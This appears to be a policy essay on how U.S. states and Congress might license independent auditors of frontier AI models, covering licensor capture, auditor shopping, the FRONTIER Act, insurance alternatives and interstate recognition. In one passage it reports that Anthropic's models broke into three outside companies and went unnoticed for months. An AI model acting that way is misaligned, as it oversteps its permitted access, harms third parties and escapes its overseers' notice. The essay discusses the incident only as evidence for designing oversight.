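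Having several licensors could also limit capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the podcast, worried that one California attorney general might watch auditors closely while the next lost interest or gave in to lobbying. Freedman agreed that the early version of SB 813 relied too much on that office. Ideally, he said, several states would license the same auditors, and if one withdrew a license, the others would investigate.

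This is the best argument for having more than one licensor, but it depends on how many approvals an auditor needs. Suppose each of five states has an independent 10 percent chance of being captured. If an auditor needs a license from every state, a bad auditor can work everywhere only if all five are captured, and the chance of that is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If a license from any one state is valid in all five, a single captured state is enough, and the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. The real figures would be less extreme because the same companies lobby in every state, but extra licensors would still reduce the risk from capture if all of them must approve an auditor and increase it if one approval is enough. Fathom's drivers' license plan resembles the second arrangement.

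The last argument is a practical one, that states can act before Congress does. Freedman has said that other states could take up California's approach and create a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal," according to the California State Senate's *In The News*. Fathom suggests that if Congress acted later, a federal body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology could take over setting the outcomes and approving IVOs. Acting early is a real advantage, and Connecticut had authorized its pilot before the FRONTIER Act reached the House.

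However, proponents no longer rely on a voluntary market for the most dangerous models. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) argues that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks. It concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield supports a mandatory federal system for the most powerful models, but would leave unreliable business agents and harmful chatbots to voluntary state markets. The case for competition among states is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that the Illinois act covers.

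### Can a licensor measure the outcome?

A regulatory market needs outcomes that the government can check. Self-driving cars are a good candidate because officials can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. A numerical target is less useful if it measures the wrong thing. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Any competent tester can check those figures, but they are weak evidence of what the model would do for a patient expert with bad intentions.

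Hadfield writes that the tests needed for serious oversight of frontier models "don't exist yet," and that nobody can say when a company has tested enough to call a system safe. Speakers at a February 2026 workshop, summarized in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, said that a typical evaluation uses a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge after hundreds of exchanges. They also said that evaluators tend to look for harms they already know how to measure. Hadfield thinks a market for auditors would attract the money and talent to build better tests. She may be right, but a state that licenses auditors in 2027 will have to choose them before those tests exist.

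Catastrophes are so rare that waiting for results won't help much in telling strict auditors from lenient ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a strict auditor and a lenient auditor have five clients each. Each of the strict auditor's clients has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each of the lenient auditor's clients has a 1 in 200 chance. Over ten years, the strict auditor has a 95 percent chance of a clean record (0.999^50) and the lenient one has a 78 percent chance (0.995^50). Both will probably have clean records, even though the lenient auditor's clients are five times as dangerous.

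A licensor could count smaller incidents instead, but only if it learns of them. Freedman and Hadfield point out that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies and nobody noticed for months. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Until then, a licensor that judged auditors by their clients' known incidents would have given Anthropic's auditor the top rating.

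For now, a licensor must judge an auditor's methods more than its results, as Hadfield and Clark's expert panel would. This approach is reasonable but leaves room for leniency, because two states' panels could apply the same written standard yet require very different levels of confidence.

Customers are less able than licensors to judge auditors. Certificates are supposed to help customers judge developers' safety practices, but if every licensed IVO can award the same gold seal, customers can't tell a strict IVO from a lenient one. A state could help by publishing how often each auditor refuses certification and what its tests turned out to miss. Companies also do not yet want independent assurance enough to support a large market, according to the workshop's speakers.

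### Would a licensor take a license away?

Hadfield relies on government oversight to prevent a race to the bottom, and she says the system is only as good as that oversight. She rejects the comparison with the credit-rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis, because the government required their ratings while shielding them from liability and barely supervising them. That distinction is fair, but the Boeing 737 MAX case, which she and Clark also discuss, is more worrying because the Federal Aviation Administration did have a duty to oversee Boeing's safety work. Its oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had reported before the crashes.

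Weil objects that a government able to second-guess auditors would have much less need for them. Hadfield and Clark reply that it is easier to supervise five or ten auditors than a thousand AI companies. This is a good reply for AI in hiring or banking, but it does little for frontier AI, where there are only a handful of developers to supervise. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that having so few clients also makes it hard to sustain several competing auditors. A licensor might then hesitate to remove an auditor because developers would have nowhere else to go.

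Under Ball's proposal, a certified developer is protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If the government revokes a lenient auditor's license, every client of that auditor loses the protection, including clients that did nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore avoid an auditor known for accepting reckless clients. But the penalty is so broad that officials might be afraid to use it, especially if the auditor certified most of the industry. The penalty also works only if certification carries a valuable legal benefit, and certification under Connecticut's pilot would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability.

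To protect auditors' independence, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off auditors' boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Freedman wants the government to check that an auditor can afford to refuse certification. If it would go bankrupt unless it certified four out of five labs, he says, it will find a way to do so. This simple test should be a condition of any license. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study that models regulatory markets, also raises the question of whether start-up auditors could avoid being bought by the companies they oversee.

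Licenses could also expire. An early version of SB 813 would have designated auditors for three years at a time, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. An official reluctant to revoke a license might be more willing to let it expire. Hadfield adds that auditors would have a commercial reason to report rivals that cut corners, which could give the licensor evidence it would struggle to find alone.

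Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch auditors easily, so that auditors keep improving. This could backfire, because developers could also more easily punish a strict auditor by leaving. Easy switching is safe only if the licensor reliably catches lenient auditors, which New York failed to do with its emissions testers despite active enforcement.

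## The case for a single licensor or for auditors the developer does not choose

Some reformers would prefer a single federal licensor for AI auditors, so that no lenient state could attract auditors or their clients. Others think the number of licensors matters much less than who picks the auditor. In New York, drivers could look for a lenient inspection garage even though the same state licensed every garage.

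### One federal license

The leading federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Its auditors would be federally licensed, although some commentary has called them state-licensed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would license IVOs. It could revoke a license if an IVO materially failed to stay independent, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO to check that they followed their safety frameworks and that the frameworks were good enough.

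IVOs would send their reports to CAISI, and state attorneys general could opt to receive them too. Nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a model it had audited. For three years, states could not enforce laws specifically regulating AI model development, but could still regulate deployment and use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expects this ban, known as preemption, to affect the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois most. It also warns that many state laws don't neatly separate development from deployment. A law on chatbots would probably survive if it governed how companies offer them to the public, but perhaps not if it required changes to how they are trained.

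House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions with changes that matter for auditors.

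| | June discussion draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire a licensed IVO | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Auditor immunity | Losses from a model the IVO audited | Losses from catastrophic risks, except death or serious injury through willful misconduct |
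| State laws it blocks | Laws on developing AI models | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| When the block ends | After three years | No end date |

The July bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. If the July bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

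The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets much stricter licensing requirements than any state law so far. An applicant must submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods current. The Under Secretary must find every element adequate before granting a license. If a model that an IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the IVO must lose its license, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule is sensible because it gives the IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing.

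The IVO must also report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Federal officials can demand the unredacted version. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer gets the report first and decides what to redact.

### A lenient licensor with no rivals

A single licensor can also be lenient, and then developers have no need to shop. If industry had the same 10 percent chance of capturing it as of capturing each of the five states in the earlier example, a single licensor would be much safer than five states that automatically accept one another's licenses, but much more dangerous than five states that each require their own approval.

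The FRONTIER Act could also produce a lenient licensor. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so an administration friendly to the industry could choose a friendly regulator. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation, which would exempt more developers, but could not lower them. The standard that IVOs must apply is also loose, because it accepts a developer's safeguards if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. An official who expected AI to cure most diseases could accept a great deal of risk under that test.

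Funding is another concern. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office about the June draft, put CAISI's appropriation at $15 million a year and said the draft would authorize $100 million. The July bill does not authorize a specific sum for licensing. It requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. Those reports could embarrass a lenient licensor, but GAO could not order it to revoke a license.

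Trahan's office argues that the federal government would not be a "single point of failure" because state attorneys general would share enforcement. That would help against developers that break the rules, but it would do little about a licensor that goes easy on auditors. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day from a developer for violations such as refusing to hire an IVO or denying it access. They could not revoke an IVO's license or demand stricter tests. Developers would face no fine under the bill for having inadequate safeguards, and stopping a dangerous model would require an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce.

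The states would also lose the power to impose a stricter audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists the Illinois act among the laws that the July bill's preemption clause targets. The clause would almost certainly also block the state-assigned evaluators in California's ASSURE Act, since it covers any duty on developers to give outsiders access for an evaluation of catastrophic risk. California's registry and its IVO designation might survive because they mainly regulate auditors, but a California designation could not substitute for the federal license. The bill would end licensor shopping for the assessments it requires, but only by making one official's judgment final nationwide.

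The bill's sponsors defend this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Duplicate audits would waste scarce expertise, but Congress could set a federal minimum and let states add to it. Trahan's office cites the Clean Air Act as a model for sharing enforcement with the states, and that law generally lets states set stricter limits on factories and power plants. The July bill shares enforcement with the states but does not let them set stricter rules.

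Immunity removes another check on auditors. Without immunity, an auditor that approved a dangerous model might have to compensate the victims. Under the July bill, victims would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's rules would be protected from liability. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since few evaluators could survive a billion-dollar lawsuit and many would refuse the work. But this much protection would leave auditors with little legal risk to weigh against the risk of losing a client.

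### A federal license would not end auditor shopping

Under both versions of the federal proposal, the developer still hires its own IVO, and the July bill does not restrict switching. A good licensor would ensure that even the most lenient IVO was competent, but developers could still compare how IVOs used their judgment above that minimum.

The July bill also does not require a license for one kind of auditor. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a third party every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. The requirements for that third party closely match those in the Illinois act. A developer too small to need an IVO could therefore shop for an auditor under federal law much as it could in Illinois.

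Critics of this arrangement have proposed three ways to reduce the developer's influence over its auditor. Insurers could judge the risk with their own money at stake, a common fund could pay auditors, or a public body could assign auditors to developers.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

In an AI Frontiers essay, Gabriel Weil argues for mandatory liability insurance in place of IVOs that developers select and pay. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk must pay for the mistake, while an auditor that does the same usually keeps its fee.

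Suppose, with invented figures again, that a policy pays $1 billion after a catastrophe. A careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, and a reckless developer has a 1 in 200 chance. The insurer's expected cost is $1 million a year for the careful developer and $5 million for the reckless one. If it mistakes the reckless developer for a careful one and charges only $1 million, it loses $4 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has good reason to inspect its clients properly or hire a strict auditor to do it. The developer can still shop for a cheap policy, but an insurer that ignores risk to win business can expect to lose its own money.

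The Institute for Law & AI also argues that insurance can push people toward precautions they would not buy for themselves. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbors, but has no reason to count their benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street does count it, because it would pay for their fires too. This reasoning applies to AI only to the extent that the insurer pays for the damage. If an AI catastrophe cost $50 billion and the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would bear 2 percent of the loss. It would gain nothing from a safeguard that cut the damage from $50 billion to $5 billion, because it would still pay $1 billion.

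Insurers may also learn of their mistakes too slowly. In the example, the reckless developer has a 95 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.995^10). An insurer could undercharge it for a decade while reporting healthy profits and paying its managers bonuses based on them. Legally requiring insurers to hold enough capital would help, but it raises the problem of licensor shopping again. In the United States, states are the main regulators of insurers, and the state where an insurer is based normally takes the lead in checking that it can pay claims. A developer might set up its own insurer, known as a captive, in a state with light requirements, so an insurance mandate would have to prohibit this.

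The most immediate objection is that insurers may not want the business. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked the government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology looked too much like a "black box." These are ordinary commercial mistakes. A large claim might be the $110 million that a solar company sought from Google over false search results. If insurers hesitate to cover such mistakes, they are unlikely to be eager to cover engineered pandemics.

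CSIS also points out that the cyber insurance market matured without developing the means of verification that would have let insurers make policyholders reduce their risk. Insurers mostly learned to price the risk instead. Weil's proposal needs them to reduce it, which is harder. They may eventually manage this, but if a state made insurance compulsory now, there might be no insurer willing to sell it at a price developers would pay, or the only sellers might be those who understood the risk least.

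Other investors might supply some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a regular return unless a defined disaster occurs. Coverage could be a condition of the developer's license, as it is for nuclear plants. A separate entity holds the investors' money as collateral, so the money would be available to victims even if an insurer went bankrupt. But investors would still need somebody to estimate the risk, and the accuracy of that estimate would be limited by the quality of the tests behind it.

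Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that if each developer bore part of the cost of its rivals' catastrophic failures, developers might form mutual insurance arrangements, as many large American law firms have, and monitor each other. Developers have expertise that ordinary insurers lack, but they would be inspecting competitors' trade secrets. They would also share an interest in keeping safety standards cheap to meet wherever outsiders bore most of the harm. A mutual insurer would probably be stricter than an auditor whose only client is the developer, but more lenient than the public would like.

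### Pooled funding for evaluators

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, the week after the Great American AI Act draft appeared. According to Fathom, the company wants standards, licensing and pooled funding to support qualified independent evaluators, and safeguards to stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. It also thinks the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. This is a significant concession because Anthropic's own models would be assessed, although the company might also gain if its rivals could no longer find easy audits.

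OpenAI's blueprint from the same period is weaker on this point. Fathom reports that under the blueprint, developers could hire their own third-party auditors, CAISI would set the audit methods but not the level of safety, and the government would only advise. Fathom favors government-licensed evaluators with financial protections, so it has a stake in the comparison.

With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. If each developer picks an evaluator and the fund then pays the bill, a strict evaluator still loses work when a developer leaves. An evaluator can be strict without losing work if the fund pays for a fixed program of work, regardless of the findings or which evaluator the developer would have preferred. Someone independent must also control the fund, because a board of developers could make evaluators as cautious about offending the industry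 as they now are about offending a client.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. The board approved the auditors, so there was only one licensor, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

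The researchers worked with the board on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly placed the other 233 under a new one, which made several changes at once:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers re-measured a random sample of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

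The researchers also took their own measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59 percent did.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on a measure combining several pollutants, with most of the reduction at the heaviest polluters. The drop in pollution matters more than the honest reporting, because honest audits do little good if companies keep polluting as much as before. In Gujarat, the worst polluters seem to have cut their pollution because the board could now identify them.

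Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more truthfully at plants where neither side had chosen the other. They could measure smoke accurately with the same equipment when their income didn't depend on pleasing the plant, so lack of skill was not the main reason for the false reports. Because plants were randomly assigned to the two systems, this is strong evidence that auditor shopping can persist under a single licensor.

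The plants in the experiment got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the results do not show that a state could succeed by copying random assignment alone. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checks might do as little as possible for the fixed fee.

### Could a public body assign frontier auditors?

California's ASSURE Act already proposes this. Moving from auditing smokestacks in Gujarat to auditing frontier models would be hard, though cost is probably the smallest difficulty. A developer large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. If its audits cost $30 million a year, a deliberately high figure, they would add at most 0.9 percent to that spending. A levy on developers could cover the cost without burdening taxpayers.

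Finding qualified auditors is harder than funding them. Any competent engineer can measure a chimney's emissions, but a specialist in biological weapons may know little about how an AI agent escapes its controls, so a purely random draw would assign some specialists to work outside their expertise. The assigning body could draw at random within each specialty, exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, and keep an auditor in place for several years so that it has time to learn the developer's systems. Developers often know who understands their models best, and this approach would lose the benefit of that knowledge. The loss is worth accepting because developers also know which auditors are likely to be lenient.

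The small size of the field is a harder problem to solve. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more qualified evaluators. An auditor assigned to one company could expect to audit it again soon, and the auditor's staff might hope for jobs there. Assignment would remove the threat of losing the contract, which is a large part of the problem, but future employment and free computing credits from the company being audited would still need separate rules.

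Re-checking is also less exact for AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney within a few weeks should get similar numbers, but two teams that attack the same model may find different weaknesses, so a missed weakness does not necessarily mean the first team was careless. A second team could still repeat a sample of the first team's tests and look for obvious omissions. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order additional assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. These would be close to Gujarat's re-checks if the developer did not choose who carried them out.

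A public body that assigns auditors could itself favor the industry. A lottery limits how much it can do so on any single assignment, but the body still decides which auditors enter the lottery. A state would still have to judge each candidate or admit auditors because another state had licensed them.

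## Whether one state's license counts in another

The pessimistic case assumes that a developer can hire an auditor licensed by a lenient state and use the audit wherever it does business. This works only if other states recognize the license. Fathom wants states to do so, and a federal license would make state recognition unnecessary. As of December 2026, no state automatically accepts another state's AI auditor license, but a few clauses in the new laws come close.

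### Illinois defers only to federal rules

Illinois is the obvious place for a developer to try using an auditor licensed by a more lenient state, because it is the only state that requires an audit. California and New York have similar laws on frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, sets its own tests of an auditor's competence and independence. An auditor with a Connecticut license would still have to pass both, and an auditor can pass them without any license.

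The act does not specify who decides whether an auditor is competent. The developer judges first, when it hires one, and the Attorney General, who alone can enforce the act, could contest that judgment in court. The developer would then present its auditor's credentials, and a judge with no background in AI safety might find a state license persuasive, even if it was easy to get. An easy license could probably do no more than this for a developer in Illinois.

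The Illinois act has a recognition clause, headed "Interoperability," that directs the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that can substitute for the act. A federal rule qualifies only if it aims to control catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and requires incident reports and independent audits on terms substantially equivalent to Illinois's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, but breaking that rule also violates the act.

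The clause covers only federal requirements, and Morrison Foerster reads it the same way in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois legislators evidently knew how to write a recognition clause but did not extend this one to other states. The clause is also unlikely to have any effect soon, since no federal statute will require such audits unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill.

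A developer may still use a single audit report for several purposes, such as meeting the requirements of both Illinois and California. But Illinois would accept the report because it met Illinois's requirements, regardless of which state had licensed the auditor.

### California accepts documents, not licenses

SB 813 goes further and requires the Government Operations Agency to try to minimize duplicate work by accepting audits and other reports "prepared to satisfy substantially similar requirements," according to the enacted text on GovBuddy. The agency may use those reports under the section on designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they also meet that section's requirements.

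If an auditor applying to become a California IVO submitted audits it did in Illinois, the agency could use them as evidence of the auditor's competence instead of asking for new work. But it could not treat the auditor as an IVO just because another state had licensed it, since the act defines an IVO as an auditor that the agency itself has designated. An audit that met another state's lax requirements would still have to meet California's.

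The phrase "substantially similar" leaves room for judgment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as built on the same core template, but Levi and colleagues note that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in Illinois and 15 days in California. The yearly Illinois audit covers the act's framework section, which does not contain the reporting deadline. California might therefore learn a good deal from an Illinois audit about a company's safety framework, but nothing about whether the company reports incidents on time.

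The agency's workload is a bigger concern than the act's wording. Newsom's executive order has shortened the agency's deadlines, and few officials anywhere can judge a frontier evaluation. A rushed agency might treat another state's license as proof of competence, although the act does not tell it to. Regulations requiring every applicant to demonstrate its own methods would prevent this.

AB 1405, the registry law, makes no exception for AI auditors registered elsewhere. Its ban on unregistered auditors, which starts in 2029, presumably applies only to audits of compliance with California law, because registrants must list the California laws under which they work. If so, an auditor that did only Illinois audits would not have to register in California.

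Under the enacted text on CalMatters, registrants must also list any relevant certifications, and the agency must publish them. An easily obtained license from another state could therefore appear on an official California website. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement, but some customers will miss the disclaimer.

Under AB 1405, a registered AI auditor who is a licensed accountant can meet the rules on independence, competence and the contents of reports by following the accounting profession's own standards. The accountant can hold either a California license or a license from another state that California lets them practice under.

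An accountant from Ohio would still have to register. But the profession's standards would replace several of the act's rules, including a 12-month ban on assigning people to audit matters they had been responsible for at the audited company. They would also replace any tougher independence or competence standards that the agency adopts later. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the act, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

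This exception is too broad, because a person can become a licensed accountant without knowing anything about frontier models. The profession's code does provide some protection by forbidding accountants to take on work they are not competent to do.

### Virginia's abandoned license and Connecticut's pilot

Virginia nearly created a license that made no exception for firms licensed in other states. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have required anyone who wanted to act as an IVO in Virginia to get a license from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, even a firm that already held a Connecticut license.

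The bill also shows why states would find licenses hard to compare. Each applicant would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, measurements and targets, and the agency would have decided whether the plan was adequate. If the plan was adequate for only some risks, the license would have covered only those. Two firms could therefore have held Virginia licenses while applying quite different standards. To judge a Virginia license, another state would have had to read that firm's plan, which is much of the work of licensing the firm again.

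Those plans could also have changed. The Virginia General Assembly's committee substitute of January 28 required IVOs to report material changes to their tests and gave the agency 180 days to reject them. It also made clear that verification was voluntary for developers.

Legislators then replaced the license with a study, and the act that passed does not specifically require the study to consider whether Virginia should accept other states' licenses. The omission is significant because whether Virginia accepted them would largely determine how much its own standards mattered.

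The auditing company BABL AI reports that Connecticut's pilot begins on July 1, 2027. The pilot is meant to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A certificate of compliance with Connecticut law might be of limited use to a state with different laws. Connecticut has so far only asked for advice on reciprocity.

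### What a certificate is worth in court

A state can make certificates valuable without requiring them by giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Fathom was already promoting this approach when Axios published *Bill spotlight* (2025), and states have since considered very different levels of protection.

Ohio's House Bill 628 would create a rebuttable presumption against liability for AI systems that a licensed IVO had verified, according to BillTrack50. A court would begin by assuming that the developer was not liable, and the injured person would have to produce evidence to overcome that assumption. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note*, verification would be voluntary, but protection from lawsuits might persuade developers to seek it.

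The Ohio Attorney General would license the IVOs, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis of the bill. If the Attorney General set low standards for licenses, injured people would bear much of the loss. FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* records no action after the bill's referral to a House committee in February 2026, but the committee held hearings in March.

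California's final act offers much less, since it only makes certain audits relevant in court, and a court would probably have considered a competent safety audit relevant anyway. Whether an audit qualifies depends on the standard the auditor followed, not on who licensed the auditor. Before the registration requirement takes effect, an auditor with a Connecticut license, or with none, could produce a qualifying audit by following the California standard.

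These benefits are also weaker in other states' courts. Courts generally apply their own rules of evidence, even when another state's law governs the rest of the dispute. A developer sued in Texas could try to show the jury a Connecticut certificate, but Connecticut's promise of evidentiary support would not bind the Texas judge. Ohio's presumption might be slightly more useful out of state, because courts elsewhere sometimes apply such presumptions when Ohio law governs the claim.

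If lawsuits over a model were spread across the country in proportion to population, Connecticut's courts would hear about 1 percent of them and Ohio's about 3.5 percent. A legal benefit limited to either state would cover far less than the 85 percent of the market that a lenient certificate needed in the earlier worked example.

### What an easy license would buy

In December 2026, a license granted on lenient terms would bring no benefit, because neither California nor Connecticut has begun approving IVOs. Suppose, though, that by 2029 some other state has licensed an auditor on such terms and current laws have not changed.

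| Work the auditor wants | Is the lenient license enough? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit in Illinois | No, and it isn't necessary | Competence and independence under the Illinois act |
| Covered audit in California | No | A place on California's registry |
| Work as a California IVO | No | Designation by California's agency |
| Verification in Connecticut's pilot | No | Connecticut's approval, limited to five IVOs |

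The license might still impress customers or make an auditor look competent to an Illinois court. Those are modest benefits, and a developer could get more of them from an auditor with a good reputation.

Developers would have much more reason to shop for a lenient licensing state if another state both required them to use a licensed auditor and accepted out-of-state licenses. Such a requirement may well come soon. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit."

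If states recognized other states' licenses, that recognition could extend further than a state intended. Suppose California accepted Connecticut's licenses, and Connecticut licensed any auditor that already held a license from a third, lenient state. An auditor could get the lenient state's license, use it to get Connecticut's, and then work in California, even though California had never examined the third state's rules. To prevent this, California would have to check how each auditor first qualified.

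### How accountants practice across state lines

Accounting is the best American precedent for states recognizing each other's licenses. Each state licenses its own accountants, but many of their clients operate in several states. The profession's model law, the Uniform Accountancy Act, addressed this with a rule called substantial equivalence. An accountant licensed in one state could work in another without a second license if the first state's requirements were substantially equivalent to the model's. The model traditionally required 150 semester hours of education, a pass in the national exam and a year of experience.

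The model law has two safeguards that would also suit a licensing system for AI auditors. First, visiting accountants accept the host state's rules and its power to discipline them, so a lenient home state can't protect them from discipline there. Second, accountants need a license from the state where they have their principal place of business. An accountant based in Los Angeles can't avoid California's requirements by getting a license in Nevada, although a company in Los Angeles may be able to hire an accountant based in Nevada.

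Substantial equivalence works for accountants largely because they all take the same exam. AI auditors have no common exam or agreed course of study. Until they do, finding two states' licenses equivalent might show little more than that the states' requirements are worded similarly.

Even a good test of equivalence compares entry requirements, not how strict licensees are with their clients. Arthur Andersen's accountants were licensed when the firm approved Enron's books. After Enron collapsed, Congress required the auditors of public companies to register with a new national board that inspects their work. Accounting therefore does not rely on state recognition alone for its most important audits, and audits of frontier developers are surely as important.

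States can also lower the common minimum. Because of a shortage of new accountants, several states, including Ohio, have let candidates replace the fifth year of study with a second year of work. Other states then had to decide whether to keep accepting accountants from those states, and many have moved toward judging each accountant's qualifications instead. The change may be sensible, since a year of work may teach as much as a year of classes, but it shows that a shortage can put pressure on a shared standard, and frontier AI auditors are far scarcer than accountants.

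Some states recognize licenses more freely. Testimony to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025) quotes Arizona's law on people who hold an occupational license elsewhere. Arizona suspends an application while a complaint against the applicant is pending in another state, and it rejects applicants with a disqualifying criminal history. These checks would catch an auditor with a bad record, but not an incompetent one whose home state had never received a complaint.

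An interstate compact would be slower than automatic recognition but safer, because the participating states agree on the terms in advance. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 45* contains one for dentists and dental hygienists, who can obtain a "compact privilege" to practice in other participating states. States that license AI auditors could write minimum standards into a similar agreement before accepting one another's licenses.

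### What the Commerce Clause allows

The Constitution almost certainly would not force a strict state to accept auditors approved elsewhere. The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have inferred from it that states may not burden interstate trade excessively, or discriminate against out-of-state businesses without a very strong justification. Neither rule requires California to accept Connecticut's approval of an auditor, so long as California applies the same tests to auditors from both states.

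In *Dean Milk Co. v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a Madison, Wisconsin, rule that banned the sale of pasteurized milk unless a plant within five miles of the city center had processed it. The Court held that Madison had reasonable alternatives, such as sending its inspectors to more distant plants and charging the cost to the producers. By the same reasoning, California could examine an auditor from Boston and charge a reasonable fee, but would struggle to defend a rule that every auditor must have its main office in California.

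Residency rules are legally risky too. In *Tennessee Wine and Spirits Retailers Association v. Thomas* (2019), the Supreme Court struck down Tennessee's requirement that applicants for a liquor store license have lived in the state for two years. A state worried about lenient licensing elsewhere should therefore test out-of-state auditors rather than exclude them because of where they come from.

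Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state rule that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. A developer might argue that five states had made it pay for five nearly identical audits of the same model. This argument would have some force against a state that refused to consider earlier audit work, but less against one that accepted any work meeting its own standards. SB 813's clause on duplicate audits could therefore help California in court as well as save auditors time.

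*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) should also reassure strict states. The Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from farms that confined breeding pigs too tightly, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state could probably defend a similar rule requiring developers that offer models there to use an auditor it has approved. Its case would be weaker if it tried to regulate audits of models with no connection to the state.

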